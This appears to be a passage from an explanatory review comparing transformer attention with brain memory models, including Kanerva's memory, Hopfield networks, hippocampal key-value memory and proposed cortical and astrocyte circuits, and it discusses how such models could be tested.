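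They also examined translation models that rescale queries and keys to a standard length and learn the temperature. The heads learned to multiply the match between query and key by 10 to 25, which corresponds to reasonable values of d in Kanerva's model. Rougher estimates for the language model GPT-2 largely agreed. This is only weak support, because the range of reasonable values is wide and was calculated by assuming that memories have random addresses. Kanerva's model also suggests rescaling the value vectors, but a GPT-2 model trained with this change performed the same as one without it.

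The link to the brain depends on a resemblance between Kanerva's model and the wiring of the cerebellum, where many small granule cells send signals to large Purkinje cells, which could add up the stored content. Bricken and Pehlevan acknowledge that the model doesn't explain how the cerebellum's inputs are synchronised, or how Purkinje cells can store time intervals. Kanerva's model also differs from a transformer's attention layer, because it stores memories for later use, while the attention layer compares items in the current text. Bricken and Pehlevan suggest that the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, may be closer to a long-term store.

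### Hopfield networks and the hippocampus

Hopfield's 1982 network completes a stored pattern from a partial or noisy version of it. The network updates its state repeatedly until it settles, ideally on the right pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2020 that a modern version with continuous values has the same update rule as attention:

new state = the sum of softmax(β q · x_j) x_j over all stored patterns j

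Here q is the current state, x_j is a stored pattern, and β controls how sharp the weights are. The formula matches attention if the network makes a single update and uses each pattern as both key and value. A transformer adds learned matrices that make the keys and values different. Bricken and Pehlevan point out that Hopfield networks also need symmetric connections, meaning that any two connected neurons affect each other equally strongly. This symmetry simplifies the mathematics but makes the networks less plausible as models of the brain.

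Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, start from the premise that the transformer "was developed without the brain in mind". They compare it with the Tolman–Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which are important for memory and navigation. The model links each place with what an animal saw there. To recall what was there, it takes the dot product of the current position with earlier ones and adds up the matching memories. This is attention without softmax if the model takes one simple retrieval step.

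To make a transformer work in the same way, the team changed it in three respects:

1. Queries and keys depend only on position and use the same matrix, while values depend only on what is seen.
2. The current position can be compared only with earlier ones.
3. A recurrent calculation updates the position vector after each movement, so a loop north, east, south and west can lead back to the starting point.

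They trained this network to predict its next observation as it moved around grids. Some entries of its position vectors developed regular patterns like those of grid cells, neurons that fire at evenly spaced places as an animal moves. But the patterns appeared in the network's recurrent part, which a standard transformer doesn't have, so Whittington and colleagues base their argument on the mathematical relationship, not on the similar patterns. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes a similar comparison and describes it as functional rather than anatomical.

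### Keys and values in human memory

Gershman and colleagues propose that the hippocampus stores keys and the neocortex stores values. The hippocampus would then work like the index of a book, which helps you find a subject but doesn't contain the text about it. They cite several kinds of evidence:

- People who had learned to associate words with locations recalled fewer locations as time passed, but the ones they did recall were as precise as before. This suggests that the memories had become harder to find, not that they had faded.
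- Rats that had received a shock in one place froze only there when tested a day later. After a week, they also froze in a different place. Putting them back in the original place briefly made the memory specific again, but not if they had damage to the hippocampus.
- People can often tell that they know the answer to a question before they can produce it. A query could match a key without the brain retrieving the value.

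This is reasonable evidence that the brain keeps the means of finding a memory partly separate from its content, but much weaker evidence that it uses the transformer's formula. Gershman and colleagues explain that many classical memory models follow from the same general equation, with a different measure of similarity or a different rule for separating similar memories. The behaviour of people and rats in these studies therefore doesn't show that the brain uses softmax in particular.

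Key-value memory is also a very general idea. In earlier work that the paper describes, Irie and colleagues proved that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a memory with its training inputs as keys and its error signals as values. If nearly every neural network contains a key-value memory in this sense, finding one in the brain doesn't show that the brain is especially similar to a transformer.

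These models of memory also have little in common with most of the attention that psychologists measure. In Posner's cueing task, people had to detect a letter on the screen, not retrieve one they had seen earlier. Visual search is more like these models, because people keep a template of the target in memory and compare it with the scene.

### Circuits that could compute attention

*Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes* (Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov, 2023) proposes that astrocytes, cells that biologists long thought only supported neurons, could help carry out the attention calculation. An astrocyte can influence the synapse, or junction, between two neurons. According to Gershman and colleagues' summary, the astrocytes in this model jointly compute how well the query matches the keys, then strengthen or weaken synapses accordingly.

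Granier and Senn (2025), in *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, propose that self-attention is computed by the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. In their model, each cortical microcolumn, a vertical group of about 100 neurons, handles one pair of tokens. Cells in its upper layers multiply the query by the key, and cells in its deep layers multiply the result by the value. Experiments support part of this model by showing that upper-layer cells control the gain of deeper ones.

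Granier and Senn consider softmax hard for neurons to compute, so their proposal departs from the transformer by using linear attention with divisive normalization. Their circuit also needs n² microcolumns for n tokens. This fits the region of a rodent's cortex that processes touch from the whiskers, which has 33 larger columns with room for about 33 microcolumns each. But an image of 1,024 patches would need about a million microcolumns, or 100 million neurons, for a single head. By their rough figure, that is ten times as many neurons as in the entire mouse cortex. The circuit also needs many copies of the same connections, and Granier and Senn leave open how the brain would learn them.

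*Implementation of a Cortico-Thalamic Transformer for understanding Language Processing* (Senn, 2025) describes a project to build and train a working version of the circuit to test whether it predicts real brain activity.

König and Negrello treat a column of cortex as a transformer block and the columns as its tokens. Sensory input supplies the values, sideways connections between columns supply the keys, and feedback from higher areas supplies the queries. Inhibition between neighbouring neurons replaces softmax. This proposal is closer to selective attention than the memory models are, because feedback can carry a goal, such as finding a red coat.

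König and Negrello's mapping between the cortex and the transformer relaxes much of what defines a transformer. In their account, the cortex doesn't need explicit attention weights and can update its activity repeatedly. They suggest that in early visual areas, fixed connections replace the comparison of queries and keys, which is the step that distinguishes attention from convolution. The mapping also changes within the article. Keys arrive through sideways connections in one part and through sensory input from below in another. König and Negrello present the mapping as a hypothesis and accept that some of their assignments are wrong or oversimplified.

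*Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (2026) proposes that local circuits built around pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, act as attention heads. It cites recordings from human cortex as motivation but says they don't establish this organisation. Granier and Senn instead compare a head to an entire cortical area, and König and Negrello compare it to a group of neurons within a column, so the three proposals can't all be right about where the heads are.

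### How to test the biological models

Some results would count against particular models:

| Model | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Kozachkov and colleagues | Blocking signals from astrocytes doesn't affect how inputs compete |
| Granier and Senn | Upper-layer cells don't respond to the match between two inputs |
| König and Negrello | Context affects the layer that receives sensory input as much as the other layers, and neurons in a column respond alike even in complex scenes |
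| Gershman and colleagues | Disrupting the hippocampus makes recalled memories less precise without making them harder to find |

The opposite results would not prove that the brain uses attention. Neuroscientists already know, for example, that feedback mainly reaches certain layers, so most theories would predict that context has a stronger effect in those layers.

A better test would be to look for an effect that gain can't explain. Suppose an animal sees a red shape on the left and a grey one on the right. If attention only changes gain, attending to the left should strengthen the signal for red in the neurons that represent the left. If the brain also mixes content as a transformer does, information about red should appear in neurons that represent the right, and the amount should depend on the match between a query from the right and a key from the left. To support the transformer's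 formula in particular, researchers would need to change the query and the key separately and show that their effects multiply.

Similar activity patterns are weaker evidence. *Neural Attention Maps Alignment in Vision Transformers and Mammalian Visual Cortex* (Jalil, Qazi and Iqbal, 2026) compared image models with recordings from mouse visual cortex. Self-attention maps and convolutional maps both corresponded significantly to the neural activity, so the correspondence can't show that the cortex uses self-attention.

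### Does likeness to the brain explain why attention works?

Kozachkov and colleagues suggest that transformers may succeed at so many tasks because astrocytes are present in almost every part of the brain. This would not follow even if astrocytes could compute attention, because the brain might not use them for that, and transformers might succeed for reasons unrelated to the brain, such as running efficiently on graphics processors.

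The best way to test the idea would be to make a network more brain-like in one respect, keep everything else the same, and see whether it improves. The few results of this kind are mixed. Rescaling the value vectors to fit Kanerva's model made no difference to GPT-2. Whittington and colleagues' transformer, which uses softmax, learned much faster than the older hippocampal model without softmax, though they warn the comparison may be unfair because they had not optimised the older model's code.

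Gershman and colleagues describe memory networks that use a fixed set of addresses modelled on the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. These networks lose accuracy gradually as they store more, as people do, whereas many memory models fail abruptly once they have stored too much. They also outperform a network trained to reconstruct its inputs. This is good evidence that ideas from the brain can improve an artificial memory, but it doesn't explain the success of the standard transformer, which learns its keys and has no fixed set of addresses.
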